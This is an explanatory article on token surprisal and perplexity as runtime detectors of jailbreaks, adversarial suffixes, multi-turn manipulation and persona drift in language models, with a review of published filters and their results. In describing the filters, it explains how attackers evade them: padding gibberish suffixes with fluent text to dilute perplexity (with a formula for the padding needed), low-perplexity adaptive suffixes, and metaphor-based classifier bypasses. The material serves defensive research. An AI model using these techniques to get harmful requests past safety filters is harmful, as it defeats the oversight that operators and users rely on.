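# Token surprisal as a runtime signal of jailbreaks, manipulation and persona drift in language models

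## What surprisal measures and which attacks it is meant to catch

Token surprisal measures how improbable each piece of a text is according to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It comes from information theory, where it is also called self-information or Shannon information. Engineers mostly use its average to train and compare language models. Since 2023, security researchers have also tried using it to detect attacks on chatbots. Some attacks contain text so improbable that surprisal alone is enough to detect them, and measuring it takes little extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. A more ambitious idea is to track surprisal through a whole conversation for signs that someone has manipulated the model, or that its usual character has changed, when no single message looks wrong.

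### From next-token prediction to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The logarithms of these probabilities are called "logprobs".

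The same computation runs over text that the model did not write. When a user's message arrives, the model produces a distribution at every position in it, so one can look up the probability it gave to whatever the user actually typed next. The surprisal of that token is

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and every halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats. Probabilities multiply along a text while their logarithms add, so the surprisals of all the tokens sum to the negative log-probability of the text as a whole.

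Perplexity condenses a stretch of text into one number. As Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it, one averages the surprisals and takes the exponential:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right).$$

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.001, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 6.91 nats. The mean is 2.82 nats and the perplexity is 16.8, about the same as for rolls of a fair 17-sided die. Most of that comes from the last token, since the first three alone have a perplexity of 4.3. If the same improbable token appears among 99 others that are as predictable on average as those three, the perplexity of all 100 is only 4.55, so one improbable token barely changes the perplexity of a long text.

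Entropy is the surprisal that the model's own distribution implies for the next position, before anyone knows which token comes:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.56 nats, and if one of the ten turns up, its surprisal is 4.61, far more than the average for that position. Now suppose that a surname is due and a thousand candidates are equally likely. The entropy is 6.91 nats, and so is the surprisal of whichever name appears. A high surprisal can therefore mean that something odd happened or merely that the position was wide open, which is why some detectors subtract entropy from surprisal and work with the excess.

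### Which text, and which model does the scoring

A detector can score the user's text, the model's reply or the whole conversation. The user's text is the obvious choice because attacks enter there.

When the software samples a reply's tokens from the model's unaltered distribution, their surprisal equals the entropy on average, by definition. A harmful reply can therefore have ordinary surprisal, because the model that wrote it also supplied the probabilities. Surprisal is more informative when the text and the probabilities come from different sources. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) deliberately creates such a case by swapping a word into a model's answer while the model is writing it, then comparing surprisal and entropy over the next eight tokens with their averages in an untouched answer. It leaves out the swapped word itself because the model did not choose it. *TERM* (2026) tracks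 entropy alone, token by token, while three open models reply to jailbreaks and to harmless prompts. Entropy fluctuates on the harmless prompts too, so the paper uses its signal to set how strongly to intervene rather than to classify the prompt.

Scoring a whole conversation means keeping the sequence of values across turns, the surprisal trajectory, and asking whether its course changes.

The probabilities can come from the deployed model or from a separate reference model. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses the deployed model. It compares the model's entropy over the user's message with its entropy over the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions at the start of every conversation. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) scores prompts with GPT-2,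 a small OpenAI model from 2019. A reference model works even when the deployed model is closed, but text that is improbable for GPT-2 may not be improbable for a current model.

Perplexity values from different scorers can't be compared directly. Models split text into tokens differently, and this alone changes the average surprisal per token. Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the scorer sees. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, so longer texts must be scored in pieces. For the same model and test text, Hugging Face reports a perplexity of 19.44 when the pieces do not overlap and 16.44 when each piece overlaps the last by half. A threshold such as "flag everything above 1,000" therefore applies only to one scorer and one procedure.

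### Who has the probabilities, and what they cost

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can get all the log-probabilities needed to compute surprisal. vLLM, an open program for serving models, can return them across the entire vocabulary for each output token, and NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes an option that returns them for the prompt.

Customers who reach a model over the internet get much less. In December 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities on request. These covered the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position of the reply. That is enough to calculate surprisal for most of the reply's tokens but not exact entropy, and it doesn't cover the user's message. The values also vary between identical requests.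 For example, GPT-4.1 returned slightly different ones each time for the prompt "x".

The newest commercial models restrict access to log-probabilities further. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless the model's reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software ignores such requests and leaves the field empty. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature had worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no longer did; a reply called this intended behaviour for the 3.X models. So for leading closed models, the company that runs the model can monitor surprisal, but an outside auditor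 has to rely on a reference model.

For a company that has the probabilities, surprisal takes very little extra computation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reuse the pass that the deployed model already makes over the prompt and add a few arithmetic operations per token. In the same study, two versions of Llama Guard, a separate model that Meta trained to judge whether text is safe, took 0.51 and 0.55 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. A reference model falls between the two, depending on its size, because it needs its own pass over the prompt but can be as small as GPT-2.

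### Four kinds of threat

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Any kind of text can meet this definition, but how well surprisal detects a jailbreak depends almost entirely on what the text looks like.

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a forbidden request. Early examples are word fragments, stray brackets and odd capitals run together after a plain sentence, so surprisal jumps where the suffix begins. Alon and Kamfonas generated more than 1,400 of these strings, and nearly 90 percent had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2, which made the first perplexity filter plausible. Later search methods also optimize for readability, and their suffixes can pass for clumsy English. In these suffixes, Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for a weaker signal, a rise in entropy that begins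 with the suffix and persists.

Fluent jailbreaks are written in ordinary prose. They may set up a role-play, wrap the request in fiction or argue for it politely, and people can write them by hand. Their wording is plausible, so there is little reason to expect them to raise the prompt's perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter over 3,000 records of such attacks at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. Any statistical trace these prompts leave must be elsewhere, perhaps in the model's uncertainty while it processes the request. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) finds such a signal in entropy computed partway through the network, but the signal weakens by the final layer, which produces the ordinary token probabilities.

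In multi-turn manipulation, the attacker spreads the work over several messages. For example, a user asks about a character in a novel, then about the character's trade, then for a scene at the workbench, then for more realism. Each message may look harmless. By the tenth, a request that would have stood out as an opening message follows naturally from the previous nine. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is given the preceding text, so it could stay flat or even fall as the manipulation succeeds. The manipulation might show up if one scored the last reply again under a reference context, such as the system prompt and the latest question alone, and compared the two values. These possibilities follow from the definition of surprisal, but the size of the difference in real attacks has to be measured.

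Persona drift can happen without an attacker. Developers train a model towards a certain character, operators may assign it another through the system prompt, and over a long conversation its behaviour can move away from both. A model acting as a patient tutor might gradually become a flatterer without breaking any policy. If drift has a statistical trace, one would look for it in replies that are likely given the conversation but unlikely given the original instructions. One theory that would predict this pattern treats the persona as a hidden variable that the model infers from the text so far.

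### Content filters and how to score a detector

Surprisal detectors compete with or supplement content filters, which are classifiers that judge whether the meaning of a prompt or reply breaks a policy. Llama Guard and Anthropic's classifiers are examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous generation judged prompts and replies separately. Attackers got past it by having the model answer in metaphors or call chemicals by innocent names, so that the reply meant little without the prompt. A newer "exchange classifier" judges the two together. People hired to attack both systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old one and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, roughly half the rate. A surprisal detector measures how probable the text is, which these filters are not designed to do, but it has no access to meaning.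 It can therefore flag gibberish on any subject and will pass a well-written request for bomb-making instructions.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent inputs that a detector flags. Small differences in this rate matter a lot because attacks are rare. Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled a stream of 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, to resemble real traffic. On that stream, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate would raise about 1,660 false alarms, more than twice the number of attacks. The first version of Llama Guard caught 85% of the attacks, and 77% of its alarms were correct, so its false-positive rate was about 1%. Anthropic's standard is stricter still. Cunningham and colleagues report that the earlier system flagged 0.38% of production traffic and the latest flagged 0.05%, including real attacks.

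AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random innocent input, so 0.5 is chance. It needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. It is less useful for deciding whether to deploy one, because a detector can rank inputs well overall and still catch few attacks at a false-positive rate that users would tolerate. AUROC also depends heavily on which innocent inputs the researchers chose. In their main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked innocent prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent suffixes, so whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models. Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). F1 shifts with the proportion of attacks in the test set, which is often one half, far higher than in real traffic.

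Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden reply, and it is the least reliable of these measures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. In 31 of the 50 replies they checked from one model, it had only translated the request back into English. Papers also often count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches a success rate of about 60% in 90 independent attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that some test sets contain "harmful" requests that are not harmful. These problems matter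 for detectors because catching an attack that would have failed anyway protects nobody. Alon and Kamfonas, however, deliberately counted every attempt as an attack because they considered malicious users worth spotting even when they fail.

Their data already show a problem for every detector of this type. Some ordinary prompts, including single words, program code and non-English text, had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, while jailbreaks written by people had perplexities similar to those of everyday prose. This raises the question of whether unusual text, or a change in how predictable text is, indicates manipulation.

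## Perplexity filters over a whole prompt

The simplest surprisal detector computes the perplexity of the whole prompt under a scoring model and blocks the prompt if the value is above a threshold. It requires no training, and the only choices are the scoring model and the threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. This filter intentionally lets all of those requests through, because it is meant to catch the strange text that attackers add to them.

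### The original test

Alon and Kamfonas tested the idea in August 2023 on attacks from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search algorithm that Zou and colleagues had published a month earlier. GCG starts with a suffix of 20 exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the target model's gradients to find swaps that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't optimize for readability, so the suffix is usually gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG against Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, with 67 harmful requests, and generated 1,407 attack prompts in 50 hours on one graphics processor. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 and about 175,000 ordinary prompts, then used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of every prompt.

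Most of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the ones that Alon and Kamfonas considered real attacks were above 200. They ignored the remaining prompts, which had not jailbroken anything in testing. These prompts still had their 20 exclamation marks and scored below 18. A row of exclamation marks is meaningless, but its perplexity is low because after the first few, GPT-2 assigns a high probability to another.

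The ordinary prompts that scored even higher than the attacks were a bigger problem. Many were very short, and with few surprisals to average, one unusual token can largely determine the result. The standard calculation skips the first token, which has nothing before it, so a two-token prompt has a perplexity of 10,000 if its second token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. One of the datasets contained 33 different one-word messages, such as "continue", "thanks" and "433", for which perplexity was undefined. Short messages also tend to depend on earlier conversation that the scorer isn't given.

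A GCG attack can't be only a few tokens long, since it consists of a complete request followed by a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore added the prompt's length in tokens as a second feature and trained a classifier with LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. With two features, the trees effectively divide a chart of perplexity against length into rectangles and give each a score. The classifier can then flag a perplexity of 5,000 in a 50-token prompt but not in a 3-token one.

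To compare the classifier with plain thresholds they used F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to recall. In terms of counts,

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. One missed attack costs as much as four false alarms. The test set held 359 machine-generated attacks (not counting the exclamation-mark prompts), 23 human-written ones and about 26,000 ordinary prompts.

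| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-generated attacks only | False alarms implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | about 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | about 50 |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | about 1 |

The last column is derived from the F2 scores, assuming that the thresholds missed every human-written jailbreak, as the classifier did. Because the published scores are rounded, the middle value could be anywhere from about 20 to 90. By the same calculation, the threshold of 400 caught nearly every machine-generated attack and flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts. Raising it to 1,000 removed most of the false alarms but missed roughly 25 of these attacks. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 with almost no false alarms, so adding length as a feature clearly helped on this data.

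It is much less clear how far that result carries over to real traffic. The ordinary test prompts came from the same seven datasets as the training prompts, and two thirds of the whole collection came from one of them. Some datasets were very uniform. For example, every prompt built from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, opened with the same instruction. Only about 4% of the ordinary prompts came from real chatbot conversations, which include messages like "433". All the machine-generated attacks came from one algorithm at its default settings. The rate of one false alarm in 26,000 therefore applies to these datasets, and a company would have to measure it again on its own traffic.

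The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. The sample is small, but such prompts have perplexity similar to that of everyday prose, so neither a different threshold nor a length feature separates them well from other prompts. In 2026, *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a related filter on fluent jailbreaks. That filter, which slides a 10-token window over the prompt, also detected none.

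### Dilution

Even a gibberish suffix can escape a whole-prompt filter if enough normal text surrounds it. Suppose a request has $n_r$ tokens with an average surprisal of $a$, and a suffix has $n_s$ tokens with an average of $b$. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{n_r a + n_s b}{n_r + n_s}\right).$$

Fluent text can hide a high-surprisal suffix by lowering the average surprisal of the whole prompt. For example, if a request of 20 tokens at 3.5 nats each is followed by a suffix of 20 tokens at 9 nats each, the average is 6.25 nats and the perplexity is about 518, far above most English prose. If a slightly longer suffix, 25 tokens at 9 nats, follows 500 tokens of fluent text at 2.5 nats, the average drops to 2.81 nats and the perplexity to about 17, compared with 12 for the fluent text alone. The suffix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100 in both cases.

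One can also ask how much padding an attacker needs. To get below a threshold $\theta$, the fluent part must have more than

$$n_s \cdot \frac{b - \ln\theta}{\ln\theta - a}$$

tokens. With a 20-token suffix at 9 nats and padding at 2.5 nats, 10 tokens of padding are enough to pass a threshold of 1,000. Getting the perplexity down to 20 takes about 240 tokens, or roughly a page of text. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, because it is easy to paste in more than enough.

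The formula treats $b$ as fixed, but the text before the suffix can change how surprising the suffix is. Padding might also make the attack fail, since GCG optimized the suffix for one particular prompt. The attacker could repeat the search with the padding in place, but this would take more computation.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public collection of attacks and defences, tested a perplexity filter that used Llama-2-7B as the scorer. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3%, but it only cut the rate of another attack, which combined a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search, from 89% to 88%. Dilution would explain the difference, because the template adds fluent text around the suffix. It isn't the only possible explanation, since a hand-written template with no suffix succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna, with or without the filter. The filter did somewhat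 better against the random-search attack on other models, such as GPT-3.5, where the success rate fell from 93% to 61%. *JailbreakBench* reused attack strings found against undefended models, so the success rates with the filter are a lower bound on what someone who knew about it could achieve.

### What length adds

Dilution also explains why longer machine-generated attacks have lower perplexity in Alon and Kamfonas's data, where they lie close to a falling line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Readers could naturally take this pattern as a signature of GCG attacks, and perhaps as the reason length was such a good feature.

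A later replication found that the pattern can be explained more simply by the way perplexity averages two kinds of text. It repeated the GPT-2 calculation and got nearly identical perplexities for the human-written jailbreaks, with a typical relative difference of 0.2%. It then simulated attacks using a model with only four parameters: the lengths and perplexities of the request and the suffix. The model combined the two parts with the same weighted average as above, ignoring any influence of the request on the suffix. When plotted over the real attacks, the simulated ones followed the same line. This comparison was made by eye, so it doesn't rule out smaller effects.

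The algebra shows why. If the suffix always has $n_s$ tokens and the whole prompt has $N$, the formula becomes

$$\ln \text{PPL} = a + \frac{n_s (b - a)}{N}.$$

A longer request lowers the prompt's perplexity because the suffix's high surprisal is averaged over more tokens. If a 20-token suffix averages 9 nats per token and the request averages 3.5, perplexity is about 1,300 for a 30-token prompt, 207 for 60 tokens, 57 for 200 and 37 for 1,000. Without the suffix, it is 33. The replication found the same effect in a more varied set of GCG prompts, some nearly 2,000 tokens long. As prompts approached 1,000 tokens, those with an optimized suffix became hard to tell from those that still had the exclamation marks.

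Length helps a classifier identify very short prompts, whose perplexity is mostly noise, and estimate how much dilution to expect. Neither use is specific to jailbreaks. A classifier trained on short requests with GCG's default suffix learns the lengths and perplexities typical of that combination, and an attacker can move outside that range by changing the length of the request or the suffix.

In principle, multiplying $\ln \text{PPL} - a$ by $N$ undoes the dilution. The result is $n_s(b-a)$, the suffix's total surplus over normal text, which is 110 nats in the last example however long the prompt is. But $a$ varies from one text to another, so the detector has to estimate it. If the estimate is off by 0.3 nats per token, the error is a tolerable 12 nats in a 40-token prompt, but 300 nats in a 1,000-token prompt, nearly three times the signal. Knowing the length therefore helps with short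 prompts but does little for long ones, where dilution is worst.

NeMo Guardrails, a library of safety checks for chatbots, instead treats longer prompts as more suspicious. It divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*. A fluent 1,000-token prompt with a perplexity of 10 scores 100 and is flagged, but a 40-token attack with a perplexity of 1,000 scores 0.04 and passes, so the check can't catch a typical GCG attack. It relies on jailbreaks being long and fluent, as they tend to be in its reference data, where it catches 31% of them and flags 7.4% of the other prompts. When NVIDIA reviewed the false alarms, it found some mislabelled examples and a substantial number of prompts that resembled system prompts, which are also long and well written.

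### Moving the threshold, or scoring less text

Later tests show how much a filter's performance depends on its threshold, which often comes from someone else's data. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) took a threshold of 175.6 from earlier work and ran the filter on harmless writing, reasoning and general-knowledge prompts. The filter flagged 12% of them, while Llama Guard flagged 2%, but it also stopped more attacks than the other defenses in some tests.

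The perplexity filter in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had the reverse problem and let through 62% of GCG prompts. GCG's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell only from 13% to 10%. The filter also let through every prompt from five other types of attack, including human-written jailbreaks and attacks spread over several turns. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to thresholds calibrated on outside datasets. That could well explain the GCG result, since the filter in *JailbreakBench* did much better against the same algorithm. It is a less convincing explanation for the human-written prompts, because Alon and Kamfonas tuned their detector on data that included such prompts and still missed every one in the test set.

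A threshold can't undo dilution either, so some defenders score only part of the text. For prompts of more than 20 words, a second check in NeMo Guardrails computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this check catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks and flags 0.04% of non-jailbreak prompts. The detection figure is weak evidence because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks. The false-alarm figure is more informative, but NVIDIA warns that it applies only to English and that other languages and program code will trigger many more alarms.

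*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's perplexity filter for instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email. The filter scores only the text that an outsider could have written, so the user's request and the system prompt don't dilute the score. It worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings and poorly against one that produced readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can still raise the perplexity of an innocent email, and an attacker who writes the whole email can lower its perplexity by adding a few paragraphs of ordinary prose.

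## Scoring windows and single tokens

Averaging surprisal over a whole prompt can hide a short run of improbable tokens. Because the scoring model gives each token its own surprisal, a detector can avoid this dilution by examining the values locally. The simplest method, windowed perplexity, averages them over short stretches of fixed length. Another method starts from single tokens and works out which neighbours to group together.

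### How windowed perplexity works

The scoring model reads the whole prompt once and assigns a surprisal to every token. The filter then cuts this list of numbers into windows of $w$ tokens, averages each window and keeps the highest average:

$$S_w = \max_j \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t \in W_j} s_t,$$

where $W_j$ is the $j$-th window. If $S_w$ is above a threshold, the filter flags the prompt. Taking the exponential of $S_w$ gives the windowed perplexity, but this doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so many implementations skip it. The cutting happens after the scoring, so a token at the start of a window still has all the earlier text as context.

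In the earlier example of dilution, 500 tokens of fluent text at 2.5 nats each brought the perplexity of a prompt with a 25-token suffix down to 17. A 10-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100. Adding another 5,000 tokens of fluent text wouldn't lower that unless they made the suffix more predictable.

The highest perplexity depends on where the window boundaries fall. If a 10-token suffix is split evenly between two windows, both windows average 5.75 nats and the highest perplexity is 314 instead of 8,100. With windows of $w$ tokens, a suffix must have at least $2w-1$ tokens to guarantee that it fills one window, which is 19 tokens for windows of 10. GCG's default suffix of 20 tokens is just long enough. If the window instead slides forward one token at a time, a suffix of $w$ tokens is enough.

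Taking the maximum creates a new problem with long prompts, because every window is another chance for a false alarm. If an innocent window exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, and the windows are independent, a prompt with $N$ windows is flagged with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 1%, that is 4% for a prompt of four windows and 63% for a prompt of a hundred. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which deals with malicious instructions hidden in documents, gives 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. To keep the false-positive rate for such a document at 1%, the filter could let only one innocent window in 40,000 exceed the threshold. Real windows aren't independent, since a document with one line of code probably has others, so the true rate should be lower than the formula gives, though it still rises with length. With a fixed threshold, a whole-prompt filter misses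 attacks in long texts, while a windowed filter flags too many innocent long texts. The defender can correct for this by setting the threshold using innocent texts of similar length.

### The first test and its false alarms

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Neel Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters. Each model scored the prompts addressed to it. The windows were 10 tokens long. Each filter's threshold was the highest value found in AdvBench's harmful requests, which for the windowed filter was the highest average of any window. The attacks were 20-token GCG suffixes that the team had optimized against Vicuna and Guanaco together.

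The windowed filter caught nearly every suffix on all five models. So did the whole-prompt filter, which missed 1% on ChatGLM and none on the others. The test couldn't have shown much of an advantage for windows, because AdvBench requests are short and do little to dilute a 20-token suffix.

To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions used for comparing chatbots.

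| Model | Attack success without a filter | Ordinary prompts flagged, whole-prompt filter | Ordinary prompts flagged, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The windowed filter raised the most false alarms on the two models on which the attack worked best, though with only five models this could easily be a coincidence. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one in ten innocent prompts. They suggested sending flagged prompts on to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

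The threshold may be partly responsible for the false alarms. It was set by the highest-surprisal window in AdvBench, whose plain English requests are a poor guide to how unusual an innocent prompt can be. Longer prompts also have more windows that could exceed it. A higher threshold would have removed some of the false alarms and probably wouldn't have missed many ordinary GCG suffixes, because their surprisal is far above that of normal text. But it would have given an attacker who knew about the filter more room to evade it.

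Jain and colleagues also tried such an adaptive attack, searching for suffixes that had low perplexity and made the model comply. As the search gave more weight to low perplexity, the attack's success rate fell below that of the harmful request with no suffix. At the highest weight before the attack became ineffective, almost all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. This is much better evidence for windows than the original test. The windowed filter can catch a suffix that has an acceptable average but contains a few very improbable tokens in a row.

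Suffix length also mattered. Under the same pressure, 17% of 20-token suffixes passed the windowed filter, compared with 32% of 10-token suffixes and 27% of 5-token ones. The 10-token suffixes also jailbroke the model most often, succeeding 52% of the time, against 32% and 34% for the other two lengths. Because these are separate counts, we can't tell how many suffixes both passed the filter and jailbroke the model. The results also depend on how good the search was in 2023. Jain and colleagues warned that text optimizers might improve quickly, and later attacks did produce fluent suffixes.

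### How long a window should be

A short window is sensitive to single odd tokens. Suppose an innocent prompt contains a rare surname with a surprisal of 12 nats, surrounded by words at 2.5 nats each. With one-token windows, the surname scores 12, higher than a typical token of a GCG suffix. With 10-token windows, the score is 3.45, a perplexity of 32. If surprisals were independent, averaging ten of them would cut their random variation by a factor of about three, but neighbouring tokens tend to be odd together, so the actual reduction is smaller.

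The gain shrinks once the window is longer than the suffix, because the window then includes ordinary text that lowers the average surprisal. A 20-token suffix averaging 9 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 8,100 in any window that fits inside it, 164 in a 50-token window and 23 in a 200-token window. In Jain and colleagues' adaptive test, a window of 10 tokens worked best on average across the three suffix lengths.

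The best window length varies in later results. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six models, against innocent prompts chosen to match the perplexity of fluent attacks. Single tokens worked best on two models, 10-token windows on three and 15-token windows on one. The differences among these lengths were mostly small compared with the variation between repeated splits of the data. Only the 20-token window was clearly bad, with the lowest F1 on every model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this to ordinary text diluting the suffix within the window.

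The best window for each model had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91, well above the roughly 0.5 of whole-prompt perplexity. The F1 scores are less impressive. Half the prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67, while on Llama-2-7B the 20-token window scored 0.68 and the best window scored 0.74.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also recorded where in the prompt the alarms fell, since a filter can flag an attack for the wrong reason. At the threshold with the best F1 on Llama-2-7B, 45% of the prompts flagged by the 20-token window were benign. Another 38% were attacks in which an alarm began before the suffix and ran into it, or in which there were separate alarms before and inside the suffix. Only 17% were attacks with alarms in the suffix alone. With single-token windows, that share rose to 46%, but 39% of the flagged prompts were still benign.

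Google got the opposite result on window length in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, where a 20-token window gave the best trade-off. It caught 81% of the unreadable attacks with no false positives and 90% at a 1% false-positive rate. The two tests used different scoring models, attacks and innocent texts, any of which could change the best length. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the perplexity filter detected 69% of the unreadable strings and none of the attacks from two methods that write readable text.

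Windows can help a little with readable attacks when the inserted text doesn't fit its surroundings. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) inserted instructions into the data for seven tasks, such as summarizing a text or detecting spam, and scored the result with Llama-2-13B. Averaged over the tasks, whole-text perplexity missed 94% of the attacks and windowed perplexity missed 80%. Windows helped most on a task that involves comparing two sentences, where they reduced the share missed from 77% to 40%. On three other tasks, windowed perplexity missed 99%. The thresholds were meant to flag at most 1% of clean data, but the windowed filter flagged up to 4% of new clean data. Each threshold was based on only 100 clean examples, too few to estimate a 1% rate reliably.

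*SCI-Defense* (2026) still uses Jain and colleagues' design, in this case to protect systems in which a language model ranks candidates such as products. It scores the perplexity of the descriptions with GPT-2 in 10-token windows and uses a separate check for manipulation written as persuasive prose. Combining the two makes sense, because the second check would miss an unreadable string, which contains no persuasion. The perplexity filter covers only the first 1,024 tokens.

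### Labelling each token

A fixed window length is hard to choose because the defender doesn't know how long the suffix will be. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoid this choice by labelling every token as ordinary or adversarial, which also gives the length of the adversarial stretch.

The method compares two explanations for each token. An ordinary token comes from the language model's distribution, so its cost is its surprisal $s_i$. An adversarial token comes from a uniform distribution over the $M$ printable tokens, so its cost is always $\ln M$. The second assumption is a deliberate simplification, since an attack algorithm doesn't pick tokens at random. If $c_i$ is 0 for an ordinary token and 1 for an adversarial one, the method looks for the labels that minimize

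$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i \ln M\right] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i.$$

The first sum measures how badly the labels explain the text. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ every time the label changes between neighbouring tokens. The third adjusts for how common the defender expects adversarial tokens to be, and a negative $\mu$ favours labelling tokens as adversarial.

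Let $\tau = \ln M + \mu$. Labeling a token adversarial lowers the objective by $s_i - \tau$, or raises it if the token's surprisal is below $\tau$. With $\lambda = 0$, the method flags every token whose surprisal is above $\tau$, including rare surnames. With a very large $\lambda$, all tokens get the same label, and the method becomes a whole-prompt perplexity filter with a threshold of $\tau$ on the average surprisal.

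The method labels a stretch of text adversarial only if its surprisal above $\tau$, summed over its tokens, exceeds the penalty of $\lambda$ per label change. Suppose that $\tau$ is 6 nats and $\lambda$ is 20. A surname at 14 nats in the middle of a sentence exceeds $\tau$ by 8, but labelling it adversarial takes two changes, a penalty of 40, so it stays ordinary. A 20-token suffix at 9 nats per token exceeds $\tau$ by 60 in total and needs only one change if it ends the prompt, so the method flags it. If five tokens in the middle of the suffix are predictable, at 2 nats each, the total is still 25 and the whole suffix keeps its label. A short window covering only those five tokens would have found nothing.

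Trying every combination of labels is impossible, because even a 40-token prompt has about a trillion. But the penalty only involves neighbours, so dynamic programming can find the best combination in one pass. At each token, the algorithm stores the cost of the best labelling that ends in "ordinary" and of the best one that ends in "adversarial". Measured relative to labelling everything ordinary, the update is

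$$\delta_t(c) = \min_{c' \in \{0,1\}}\left[\delta_{t-1}(c') + \lambda|c-c'|\right] + c\,(\tau - s_t).$$

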